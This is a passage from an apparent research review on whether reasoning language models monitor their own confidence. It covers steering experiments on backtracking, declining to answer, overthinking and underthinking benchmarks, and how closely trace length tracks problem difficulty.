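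The closest experiment tested models that judge answers rather than models that backtrack. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserted four true statements into the reasoning behind an answer, interrupting its flow. Almost all the judging models then accepted the answer less often, as would be expected if they used fluency as a sign of truth. But the statements also made the reasoning less coherent, and a careful human judge might trust an argument less if it kept wandering off the subject.

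Plausibility is even easier to confuse with fluency. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers to questions involving images. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made the models reject it less often, by about 13 percentage points on average, and a deliberately persuasive explanation did not reduce rejections further. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected wrong answers more often when an explanation was included. An explanation adds reasons as well as smooth prose, so the judges may have been responding to the reasons and not to how easily the text read.

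## Whether internal confidence causes backtracking

When confidence and backtracking vary together, either could cause the other, or the difficulty of the problem could cause both. Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing a model's confidence in the middle of a trace. Cheng and colleagues did this with three open 32-billion-parameter models: Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

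### From stated confidence to a direction

The researchers looked for answer proposals, where a model could either stop or carry on. They collected four traces per problem on up to 200 problems from each of five problem sets, and had a second language model mark the proposals. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counted, but "Maybe the answer is X" did not. Checked against 60 traces the researchers had marked by hand, about 89% of the sentences the second model selected were real proposals.

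In about 87% of the traces, the model gave the same answer at every proposal, across about eight proposals. So at each proposal it is usually either stopping or going over the same answer again, rather than choosing between different answers.

The models stated their confidence after each proposal on a scale from 0 to 9. This confidence was only weakly related to whether they stopped there, with a rank correlation of 0.15. The highest possible correlation was 0.59, because so few proposals are final. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01.

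The confidence direction, which is the average activation at high ratings minus the average at low ones, was very similar across the five problem sets, with cosine similarities of at least 0.85. Changing the rating scale also made little difference. This consistency is encouraging because *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering is unreliable mainly when the activation differences behind a direction don't point the same way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the two groups of activations are clearly separate.

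For comparison, Cheng and colleagues built a commitment direction by subtracting the average activation at earlier proposals from the average at final ones. Since this direction is derived from the difference between proposals where the model continued and those where it stopped, it should be good at controlling whether a model stops.

### Steering the probability of "wait"

The researchers added or subtracted each direction at the last token of a proposal. They then measured the probability that the next word would be one of seven backtracking words, such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". The table shows the average change over 500 proposals, in percentage points.

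| Model | Direction | Subtracted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | +36 | −22 |
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | +26 | −30 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | +42 | −22 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | +40 | −24 |
| Distilled Qwen | Confidence | +40 | −34 |
| Distilled Qwen | Commitment | +43 | −38 |

The confidence direction worked about as well as the commitment direction, even though it came from answers to a question that models don't face in ordinary reasoning.

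The reverse did not hold, since subtracting the commitment direction lowered the distilled model's stated confidence by only 0.3 points, compared with 5.2 for the confidence direction. The two directions are also almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028.

This asymmetry would make sense if confidence came first and influenced stopping at a later stage. To see what each direction encodes, Cheng and colleagues looked at which words it makes more or less probable. Olmo's confidence direction has words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. Its commitment direction makes "However" and "But" less probable and the marker that ends the reasoning more probable. The commitment direction therefore seems to lie close to the choice of the next word, so changing it would leave an earlier confidence signal untouched. The layers fit this order in Olmo, where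 the confidence direction works best at layer 23 and the commitment direction at layer 43, but in the distilled model both work best at layer 46. The same asymmetry would also appear if the confidence direction simply had broader effects.

Confidence tends to be higher late in a trace, so the direction might just encode that the trace is nearly finished. To test this, the researchers rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking words. They also tested whether the confidence question was only measuring the probability of a backtracking word. A direction built from that probability changed stated confidence by less than 0.6 points, so this explanation fails too.

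Neither control rules out the copyist, a hypothetical model that backtracks where a human writer would be unsure. The confidence question is the start of a first-person sentence that continues the trace, so a model could complete it by predicting what the trace's writer would say. The direction might then represent how sure that writer is. If so, adding the direction would make "wait" less likely because confident people seldom write that word, without changing any estimate of the model's own chance of error.

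### Rewriting the sentence instead

Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with editing the visible text. When a model had followed an earlier proposal with a backtracking word, they either replaced the proposal with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", or added such a sentence after it. They replaced final proposals with a hedged sentence, such as "Perhaps the answer is X". The table again gives the change in the probability of a backtracking word, in percentage points.

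| Intervention | Olmo 3 | Qwen 3 | Distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an earlier proposal with a confident sentence | +1 | +1 | −6 |
| Add a confident sentence after an earlier proposal | −3 | −14 | −31 |
| Add the confidence direction at an earlier proposal | −48 | −70 | −71 |
| Replace a final proposal with a hedged sentence | +30 | +32 | +33 |

Making the wording more confident did little to prevent backtracking, but there was little hedging to remove because the definition of a proposal had already excluded most hedged sentences. The result is therefore weak evidence against the hedge reader, the imagined model that backtracks after words like "probably". When the researchers added hedging, backtracking words became much more probable. The models evidently respond to hedges, as the pattern explanation predicts, but something else must prompt most of the backtracking that follows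 an unhedged proposal. It could be a signal in the activations or something earlier in the text.

Adding text was better than steering at making the models stop reasoning. In Qwen 3, a confident sentence raised the share of traces that finished reasoning within 128 tokens by 27 percentage points, compared with 16 for steering. But the neutral sentence "So the answer is X" raised it by 18 points. Much of the text's effect therefore came from restating the answer.

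### Longer and shorter traces

Changing the next word may have little effect on the rest of the trace, so the researchers also steered every token after a proposal. For each model, they chose steering strengths that left accuracy almost unchanged. After earlier proposals, adding the confidence direction shortened the remaining text by an average of 1,323 tokens and reduced the number of further proposals by about four. Subtracting it lengthened the text by 2,511 tokens and led to about five more proposals.

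In one trace, the distilled model had correctly worked out that a lunch cost 155 dollars. Continuing from that text without steering, it wrote that it was confident and stopped. Continuing from the same text with the confidence direction subtracted, it gave the same answer, went back over the problem and then wrote "Wait, hold on, let me think again".

Some of the lengthening could be a side effect of disturbing the model. Ward and colleagues found that even random noise in the activations made a small model write "wait" more often. But noise would not explain why adding the direction shortened traces. Steering too strongly did impair the models. Doubling the strength of subtraction in Qwen 3 lengthened the text after earlier proposals by almost 20,000 tokens and lowered accuracy over all proposals by 41 points.

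Accuracy stayed level at the weaker steering strengths partly because backtracking corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. When Olmo proposed a wrong answer to a problem it sometimes solved, it went on to the right answer 16% of the time without steering, 11% with confidence added and 18% with confidence subtracted. When it proposed a right answer to a problem it sometimes failed, it ended up with a wrong answer 7% of the time without steering, 4% with confidence added and 9% with confidence subtracted.

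Steering Olmo toward higher confidence reduced its accuracy more when the steering began early in a trace. Gentle steering from the first token shortened its traces by 15% and lowered its average accuracy by 2.3 points. When the steering began after 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. This fits the evidence that backtracking matters most while the answer is still undecided.

### Features just before "wait"

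An experimenter can also work backwards from the word "wait" to the internal states that precede it. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They broke its activations down into 32,768 features, directions that are each active in only a few contexts. They estimated how much each feature changed the probability of "wait" at the token just before the word, then examined the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

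Amplifying the features that promote "wait" often produced nothing but "WaitWait...", so many of them may just encode the word. The features that suppress "wait" had more varied effects. In a trace about finding three primes that add up to 100, one sent the model back to its initial approach, and another made it repeat "I don't know". The second feature suggests that uncertainty doesn't always lead to backtracking, because it produces expressions of uncertainty but suppresses "wait". But this was a single trace, and the repetition may have come from steering too hard.

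Troitskii and colleagues also tested four features on 100 maths problems. Amplifying any of them lengthened the responses by 21% to 45%, even though three of the four suppress "wait". Accuracy stayed close to the original 81% with those three but dropped to 61% with the fourth, which promotes "wait". A model can therefore reason for longer without a stronger signal for "wait", and strengthening that signal can make the model less accurate.

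Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, used a similar method to find features that are active around words such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". They report that, on a set of 500 maths problems, the largest accuracy gain from amplifying such a feature was 2.2 points and the largest increase in trace length was 20.5%, but these came from different features. Amplifying a feature they interpreted as uncertainty raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7% (four more problems out of 30) and slightly shortened the traces.

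Labels like "uncertainty" may also overstate what a feature represents, since a feature that seems to represent doubt might just respond to the word "maybe". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, inserted a few words associated with supposed reasoning features into text that contained no reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of the features became active.

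In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built directions for whole behaviours. They had GPT-4o label the sentences in traces from distilled R1 models by behaviour. For each behaviour, they averaged the activations in and just before the relevant sentences and subtracted the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction increased backtracking, and subtracting it reduced it. Directions for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples worked the same way.

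Venhoff and colleagues found that most of these directions were distinct. This suggests expressing doubt and changing course are partly separate in the activations, as do the near-perpendicular directions in the 32-billion-parameter models. But the researchers built each direction from the behaviour it was meant to control, so being able to control the behaviour this way is little evidence of what normally triggers it. The same limitation applies to the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found in a base model.

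### Declining to answer

The animal experiments tested whether monkeys would skip questions they were likely to get wrong. The closest equivalent for language models is the four-phase experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The models answered factual questions with four options, without using a chain of thought.

In the first phase, the models had to answer all 1,000 questions. The researchers calculated confidence from the probability the model gave its chosen option, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

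In the second phase, the models could decline to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from the first phase helped predict which ones. The standardised effect of confidence was 0.99, about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its subject and wording, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. With an extra 10 points of confidence, GPT-4o was about 12 points less likely to decline. The measure of difficulty was GPT-4o's own success rate over 20 attempts with the options in different orders, so confidence helped predict declining even after accounting for how hard the question was for this model.

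GPT-4o's control is weaker than the size of that effect can suggest. Confidence explained only a modest part of the variation in declining (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be perfect). Declining more than half of the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the rest only to 69.1%.

The third phase used steering to change the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, which declined 28.2% of questions without intervention. At the strongest settings, lowering confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and increasing confidence reduced it to 7.0%. The researchers estimated that 67.1% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26.2% from a change in how Gemma used its confidence to decide whether to answer.

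This breakdown is less informative than it looks. The measure of the confidence shift was

shift = change in confidence in the best answer − change in confidence in declining

Gemma declined whenever declining was the most probable option, so the shift measures almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain. The steering direction might also encode a willingness to decline as well as confidence, because the researchers built it by comparing 25 questions on which the best answer was far ahead of declining with 25 on which it was only slightly ahead. The confidence direction in Cheng and colleagues avoids this circularity because the ratings used to build it did not refer to backtracking.

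In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to decline if their confidence was below a threshold *T*, which they varied from 0% to 100%. In GPT-4o, the threshold and the model's own confidence had about equally large effects. The threshold at which it declined half the time was approximately

*T*₅₀ = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have *T*₅₀ equal to its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o's *T*₅₀ was about 46%, so it declined far too often. Its decisions still depended on both its confidence and the new instruction, so a fixed habit of declining certain kinds of question can't explain them.

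Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models use confidence in the same way to decide when to backtrack. A model decides once whether to decline to give an answer, but its uncertainty can build up or disappear over thousands of tokens in a reasoning trace.

### A more cautious result

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, found weaker self-monitoring in a similar task, the Delegate Game. A model either answers a question itself or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. To maximise the team's score, the model should keep the questions it is likely to get right.

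Many of the 17 models did this to some extent. After accounting for visible signs of difficulty, the correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer never exceeded 0.3. The correlation with the entropy of the model's earlier answer was stronger, at nearly 0.5 in the best case. Newer models generally did better, but the newest in the study date from August 2025. The entropy measure was also poorly suited to reasoning models, because they were nearly certain of almost every answer by the time they gave it.

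Ackerman also asked models what share of college-educated people would know each answer. Combined with other visible features of the question, these estimates often predicted the models' decisions at least as well as the models' own correctness or entropy did, which is how the copyist would behave. Some models passed on questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its team's score above what the better player could have achieved alone.

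The large apparent effect of confidence on GPT-4o's decisions to decline could come partly from how hard GPT-4o expected people to find the questions. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for how hard the questions were for GPT-4o, but not for this expectation. The expectation is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because entropy still predicted most models' decisions in the Delegate Game after Ackerman controlled for it.

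In another game, a model was told that its earlier answer was wrong, without being shown that answer, and had to choose a different one. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have. This weakness matters less for backtracking, because a reasoning model has its earlier answers in the trace.

### How large a push steering needs

Steering can change behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared two cases. In the first, they trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then altered the activations that represented a state but left the written text unchanged. One model correctly applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time on one version of the task and 91% on another,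 so later computation clearly used the altered activations as a record of the state.

The other case used standard steering directions, one for changing verbs to the past tense and one for translating into Spanish. Both worked, but they were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference in activations between prompts that showed the task properly and prompts with scrambled examples. When Shih and colleagues reduced them to that typical length, less than 2% of the reference effect remained. At their original length, the directions had produced the right output without recreating the state in which the model normally produces it.

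The same could be true of confidence. Cheng and colleagues steered single tokens by adding a vector as long as the average activation at that layer. They used smaller vectors to steer whole traces, and the vectors in the experiments on declining were smaller still, at no more than 6% of the average activation. But even a vector of that size could exceed the natural difference between a confident and a doubtful model. The backtracking experiment set the strength relative to the whole activation rather than to that difference, so it doesn't show what an ordinary change in confidence would do.

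Without steering, activations in Olmo and Qwen lay further along the confidence direction at proposals where the model stopped. The rank correlations were 0.49 and 0.64 (the maximum possible was 0.87), much stronger than those for verbalised confidence. In the distilled model, the correlation was zero. Its activations predicted the probability of a backtracking word, but not whether it would stop. Yet steering along the confidence direction changed that probability more in the distilled model than in the other two, so a strong response to steering doesn't show that a model normally relies on the direction to decide when to stop.

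Olmo and Qwen went through reinforcement learning, while the distilled model learned by imitating R1's traces. Reinforcement learning may connect confidence to stopping, but the three models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Models can also end a trace for reasons other than confidence. Cheng and colleagues noticed that models sometimes give up, remarking on how much time they have already spent, and settle for an answer they don't express confidence in. A model may therefore stop just because it has written a great deal.

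### Scoring the four conditions

The working definition of procedural metacognition requires an internal signal that varies with the quality of the model's processing, changes that processing, and does so because of the information it carries. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

| Condition | Backtracking | Declining to answer |
|---|---|---|
| An internal signal | Probably met | Probably met |
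| Covaries with quality | Uncertain | Partly met |
| Changes the processing | Met under steering, but less clear without it | Met under steering, and confidence predicts declining without it |
| Does so because of that information | Not established | Some indirect support |

It is unclear whether the confidence direction linked to backtracking tracks the quality of a model's answers, because it comes from verbalised confidence. In Kumaran's earlier study, verbalised confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. Cheng and colleagues related the direction to stopping and to backtracking words, but not to correctness. The direction might therefore control how willing a model is to commit to an answer, and be only loosely connected to its chance of error.

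When models decline to answer, the connection to correctness exists but can be weak. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues found no further information about correctness that influenced the decision to decline. A poor signal can still count as monitoring, as it did for the students who stopped studying when they could recall only half of the material.

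Models' ability to follow instructed thresholds indirectly supports the last condition, because it suggests that they can treat confidence as an estimate and compare it with a standard. There is no equivalent result for backtracking. If low confidence leads to "wait" only because people write that way when they are in doubt, the signal causes backtracking but doesn't serve as information about the model's own errors. The steering experiments used models that were already trained, so they can't show whether low confidence came to trigger backtracking because doing so corrected more answers.

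## How much thinking a problem needs and how much it gets

Backtracking and re-checking both use tokens. A model that monitors its own reasoning should use them where they are likely to improve the answer, so the amount it writes should vary with the problem. Testing this requires a standard for how much reasoning a problem needs.

### When another step is worth its cost

The usual standard comes from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who studied how a machine with limited time should choose its computations. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, sums up this line of work as asking whether another computation promises enough improvement to justify its cost. A reasoning model should therefore continue as long as

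expected gain in the chance of a right answer > cost of the extra reasoning

Suppose a model reasons in blocks of equal length, and its chance of being right is 0.60 after the first block, 0.80 after the second, 0.88 after the third and 0.90 after the fourth. Suppose also that the user would give up three percentage points of accuracy to avoid waiting and paying for another block.

| Blocks written | Chance of being right | Gain from the last block | Cost of blocks after the first | Chance minus cost |
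|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The model should stop after the third block, with a 0.88 chance of being right. Stopping after the second would be underthinking. Writing the fourth would be overthinking, even though it would make the answer slightly more likely to be right. If the penalty per block were only 0.01, the fourth would be worth writing, so the right amount of reasoning depends on the user as well as the problem. It also depends on the model. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem that is trivial for a strong model may need long deliberation from a weaker one, and that the amount needed changes as the trace unfolds.

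This rule looks only one block ahead, so the model underthinks when the gains come late. If the chances were 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 and 0.90, the second block would add 0.01 but carry a penalty of 0.03, so the model would stop at once with 0.60. Writing all four blocks would have given it 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. A puzzle that depends on one late insight follows this pattern, and a model can handle it only by estimating the possible gain from a longer stretch of reasoning.

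The rule also means that neither difficulty nor confidence alone determines how much effort a problem should get. If another block would raise the chance of being right only from 0.05 to 0.06, it isn't worth writing, even though the current answer is almost certainly wrong. Low confidence is a reason to continue only when more reasoning is likely to help. A model that stops working on a problem it has almost no chance of solving may therefore be controlling its effort well.

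### People settle for less as time passes

People seem to use a simpler rule than expected gains. They answer once they feel confident enough, and the psychologist Rakefet Ackerman (not the Ackerman of the Delegate Game) proposed that the confidence they require drops the longer they work. Someone might insist on being 90% sure after ten seconds but settle for 60% after two minutes. This diminishing criterion would explain why people often have little confidence in the answers that took them longest. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) finds a related idea in the work of Nelson and Narens, in which confidence thresholds shift to balance accuracy against the effort of searching.

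Lowering the standard as time passes can be sensible. If two minutes of work haven't produced a good answer, the problem is probably harder than it looked, and a third minute is less likely to help. Someone who held out for 90% confidence would never finish a problem on which they could only reach 70%. Cheng and colleagues saw models give up after remarking on how long they had worked, which is a little like lowering the standard. But a model could also have learned to make such remarks from human writing, without lowering any standard.

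### Thirteen solutions to a sum

The best-known example of overthinking comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (December 2024), in which an early reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved the sum in the title 13 times within one response. It typically wrote two to four complete solutions to ordinary maths problems, and both it and DeepSeek-R1 tended to write more on easier problem sets. Kang and colleagues later found that models also tended to re-check more after their first answer when the problems were easier. The stopping rule predicts the opposite, since another solution can hardly improve an answer that is already almost certain.

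Underthinking is harder to recognise because the traces can be very long. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) counted how often QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and similar models switched to a new approach on difficult maths problems, often with the word "alternatively". Wrong responses used 225% more tokens than right ones and contained 418% more switches. If both figures refer to whole responses, the models spent over a third fewer tokens on each approach when they failed. The paper concludes that they abandoned promising approaches too early. A model can therefore spend too many tokens on a problem overall but too few on each approach. But wrong responses come mostly from harder problems, where more approaches are dead ends and leaving them quickly may be right.

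*OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) measures both faults and combines them in one score:

score = 2*OU* / (*O* + *U*)

Here *O* is accuracy on simple questions, with a deduction for thinking tokens, and *U* is accuracy on hard reasoning problems. Their harmonic mean is low if either number is low. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking had an *O* of 97.4 and a *U* of 32.1, for a score of 48.3. Magistral Small, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, scored only 11.2. The company's non-reasoning Mistral Small 3.2 scored 16.6, presumably because it had no deduction for thinking tokens. This makes the score a weaker test of control, because a model that never varies its effort can beat one that tries to.

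The most disputed result is that reasoning models can put less effort into harder problems, where they would seem to need more. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave models puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Traces grew longer with difficulty up to a point, then became shorter as accuracy collapsed, even though the models had tokens left. Critics replied that some of the tasks were impossible. A tower with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, too many to write out within the token limit, and some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

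Under the stopping rule, a model should reason less when no amount of reasoning could produce an accepted answer. This doesn't justify shorter traces in every failure, since the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes only 1,023 moves. Models also don't generally write less when they fail at a task. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors clustered in extremely long responses on HiToM, a difficult test of reasoning about what characters believe, though this pattern was weaker on two easier tests.

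### What long traces mean

Long reasoning traces are often wrong in some models but not in others. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's traces on MATH-500 into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in a group below the median length and was only 44.4% in the longest group. Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still 84.4% accurate in its longest group, a few points below its peak. Chen and colleagues found that R1 normally solves over 96% of MATH problems, so a length limit may have cut off some of its longest traces. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports slightly better results for longer traces when models extracted causal relationships from real texts. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest.

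These comparisons mix problems of different difficulty, so they can't show whether a model keeps going when an attempt is failing. Wang came closer by comparing attempts at the same problem, using data from six open-weight reasoning models and from people. The main task was a set of 400 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule that transforms coloured grids. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models produced longer traces when they failed. Overall, the ratio of failed to successful length was about 1.9 times as high in the models as in people.

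Wang suggests that people persist selectively. In the quickest quarter of failed human attempts, people typically made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter, so some gave up early and others worked hard without success. Those who gave up early may have judged the odds well, or they may have been bored. The evidence about models is weaker because each model attempted each puzzle only once, so Wang was comparing different models on the same puzzle. Weaker models may write more and fail more, even if no individual model writes more when it fails. On a test of relational reasoning, successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, though each model made only five to eight errors there.

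### Trace length and human solution times

Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether models write more on the problems that take people longer. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, then timed the people and counted the models' tokens. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while the coloured-grid puzzles took the most of both. For DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives a correlation between human time and model length of 0.97 across the averages of the seven types, and an average correlation of 0.57 across problems of the same type. The 0.97 is based on only seven points, and the 0.57 means that human times account for about a third of the variation in length within a type. The within-type correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, according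 to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

Long questions take people longer to read and also prompt longer traces, which could explain why the time people take correlates with trace length. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, and the correlation remained highly significant for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

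Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that the reasoning tokens may not help the model solve the problems. On six of the seven tasks, they varied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning from none to the high setting, and accuracy hardly changed on five. The model also wrote about as much when adding two-digit numbers as when adding single digits, which people find easier. They suspect that the model learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions and now reproduces that pattern.

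The first result is good evidence of overthinking. If a model is about as accurate without a trace, most of the trace was unnecessary. But this doesn't show that trace length is unrelated to difficulty, because a model could write longer traces for harder problems and still write too much on both hard and easy ones.

Hu and Wang then tested arithmetic more thoroughly, with comparisons such as addition against subtraction and sums with and without carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder version produced longer traces. This contradicts Vankov and colleagues' impression from 12 sums, but the traces may be longer simply because a calculation with more steps takes more words to write down, whether or not anything in the model estimates how hard it is.

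Hu and Wang cite an earlier finding that is harder to reconcile with Vankov and colleagues' explanation. When researchers trained smaller models to imitate the traces of reasoning models, the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 in the teachers to 0.34 in the students. If the correlation came only from copying longer solutions to harder problems, the students should have kept more of it. Reinforcement learning seems to contribute to the correlation. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar difference in the activations, where confidence was related to stopping in two models trained with reinforcement learning but not in a distilled one.

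Still, a match with the time people take can't show that a model monitors *itself*. A model that copies human writers' hesitations would match human times better than a model that monitors itself but has different strengths and weaknesses from people.

### When the mazes change

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied mazes, whose difficulty they could measure exactly by counting the operations the A\* search algorithm needs to solve them. A\* finds the shortest path through a maze by repeatedly exploring the most promising cell. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a log of A\*'s operations followed by the solution. The model learned to write such a log as its trace before giving a path.

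On new mazes of the same kind, the model gave a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its trace visibly followed the length of A\*'s log. On mazes generated by a different method, the connection disappeared. Palod and colleagues also tested the model on 100 grids with no walls, which A\* solves easily. The model found a valid path on five, and on some of the others it wrote until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens. They conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs.

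The experiment shows that trace length can follow difficulty without adaptive effort, because a model that only imitates logs will write long ones where the originals were long. The correlations that de Varda and colleagues found therefore aren't enough on their own to show adaptive effort. But the model doesn't represent DeepSeek-R1 well. It had no reinforcement learning, so nothing in its training rewarded it for using a trace well, and it had seen only one kind of maze. An empty grid is also easy for A\* but hard for a model that has seen only corridors. Writing 32,000 tokens to no effect is a mistake, but a long trace on an empty grid isn't obviously one if the right amount of effort depends on the solver.

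### Models that predict failure and carry on as before

A more direct test compares a model's effort with its own forecast of success. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 100 problems to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Before attempting each problem, and without working anything out, the model rated its feeling of knowing the answer from 0 to 1. Afterwards, it rated its confidence in its result. Most ratings separated right from wrong answers reasonably well. DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings had an AUROC of 0.72 before the attempt and 0.76 after it.

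The researchers then compared how much each model reasoned on the problems where its confidence was lowest and highest. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, as one would expect of adaptive effort, but several open-weight models wrote more. No model consistently reasoned more when its confidence was low.

The stopping rule could justify this behaviour if the low-rated problems were hopeless, but Cao and colleagues' next experiment suggests they weren't. The researchers built a harness, a program around the model, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each attempt, a small classifier used the two ratings to decide whether to accept the answer or ask for another attempt. On a new attempt, the model received its earlier answers and its stated doubts about them, but not its earlier reasoning. A separate judge then picked one of the attempts.

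| Sonnet 4.6's confidence after its first attempt | Accuracy of the first attempt | Accuracy with the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16% | 42% |
| Medium | 36% | 55% |
| High | 67% | 64% |

Over 1,859 questions, more effort raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% and its average cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. The gain came from questions the model had predicted it would get wrong, while accuracy fell slightly on those it had predicted it would get right. Unless the user cared very little about accuracy, the model had been thinking too little about the questions it predicted it would get wrong.

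It is less clear how much of the gain came from the ratings. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the harness reached 47.0%, and the same number of retries on randomly chosen questions reached 45.7%, a difference of about one question. The full test is more encouraging. The harness scored higher than making four attempts at every question and having a model choose the final answer, which reached 53.7% at $1.42 per question, and it cost little more than half as much. But the harness also gave the model its earlier doubts, which may have helped regardless of how the questions were chosen.

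The confidence ratings seem to depend more on the problem than on the attempt. The standard deviation of Sonnet 4.6's confidence was typically 0.048 between attempts at the same problem and 0.270 between problems. The ratings would help a model decide which problems deserve more work but would hardly help it notice that the current attempt is going wrong.

Other tests find the same gap between forecasts and actions. In *MIRROR* (2026), 13 of 16 models systematically failed to make suitable decisions based on what they knew about their abilities, which the paper attributes to control rather than monitoring. Some of the models in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also rated themselves informatively, but their decisions about when to decline a task did not reflect those ratings.

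### Planning a budget in advance

Students in an exam divide their time among questions before they have answered any. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, set 20 models a similar task. Each model saw up to about 30 problems at once and received half the tokens it had needed to attempt them all earlier. It had to choose which problems to attempt, in what order, and how many tokens to allow for each. The researchers scored the plan against the recorded costs and results of the earlier attempts:

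efficiency = (problems solved by the plan − solved in random order) / (solved by the best plan − solved in random order)

A plan's efficiency is the share of the possible improvement over a random order that it achieves. If a random order solves 6 problems, the best plan solves 14 and the model's plan solves 8, the efficiency is 2/8, or 0.25. The models averaged 0.10 when only the choice and order of problems counted, which is only slightly better than a random order. When the token allowances were binding, the average fell to −0.60, which is worse than a random order. Reasoning before planning didn't reliably help.

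Binding allowances are a severe test, because a plan that allows 2,900 tokens for a problem that takes 3,000 uses all 2,900 without solving it. Trace lengths vary from one attempt to the next, so even a model with excellent self-knowledge would sometimes allow too little. But the models' estimates of how much they would write were worse than no estimates, since dividing the budget equally among the problems a model had chosen recovered 57% of the loss that binding allowances had caused.

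A model that forecasts its effort badly could still control it well, because it gets new information as it works. When it decides whether to write "wait", for example, it has the whole trace so far. TRIAGE deliberately withholds that information.

### Putting a price on tokens in training

Models rewarded only for right answers are unlikely to stop thinking at the right time, because the reward doesn't depend on how many tokens they use. Developers can add a penalty for using more tokens. If training gave 1 for each right answer and subtracted 0.03 for every block after the first, the best policy in the earlier example would be to stop at 0.88.

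Wen and colleagues use a relative price. A wrong answer gets a fixed penalty, however long the trace, and a right one gets

reward = *r* + λ × (longest − length) / (longest − shortest)

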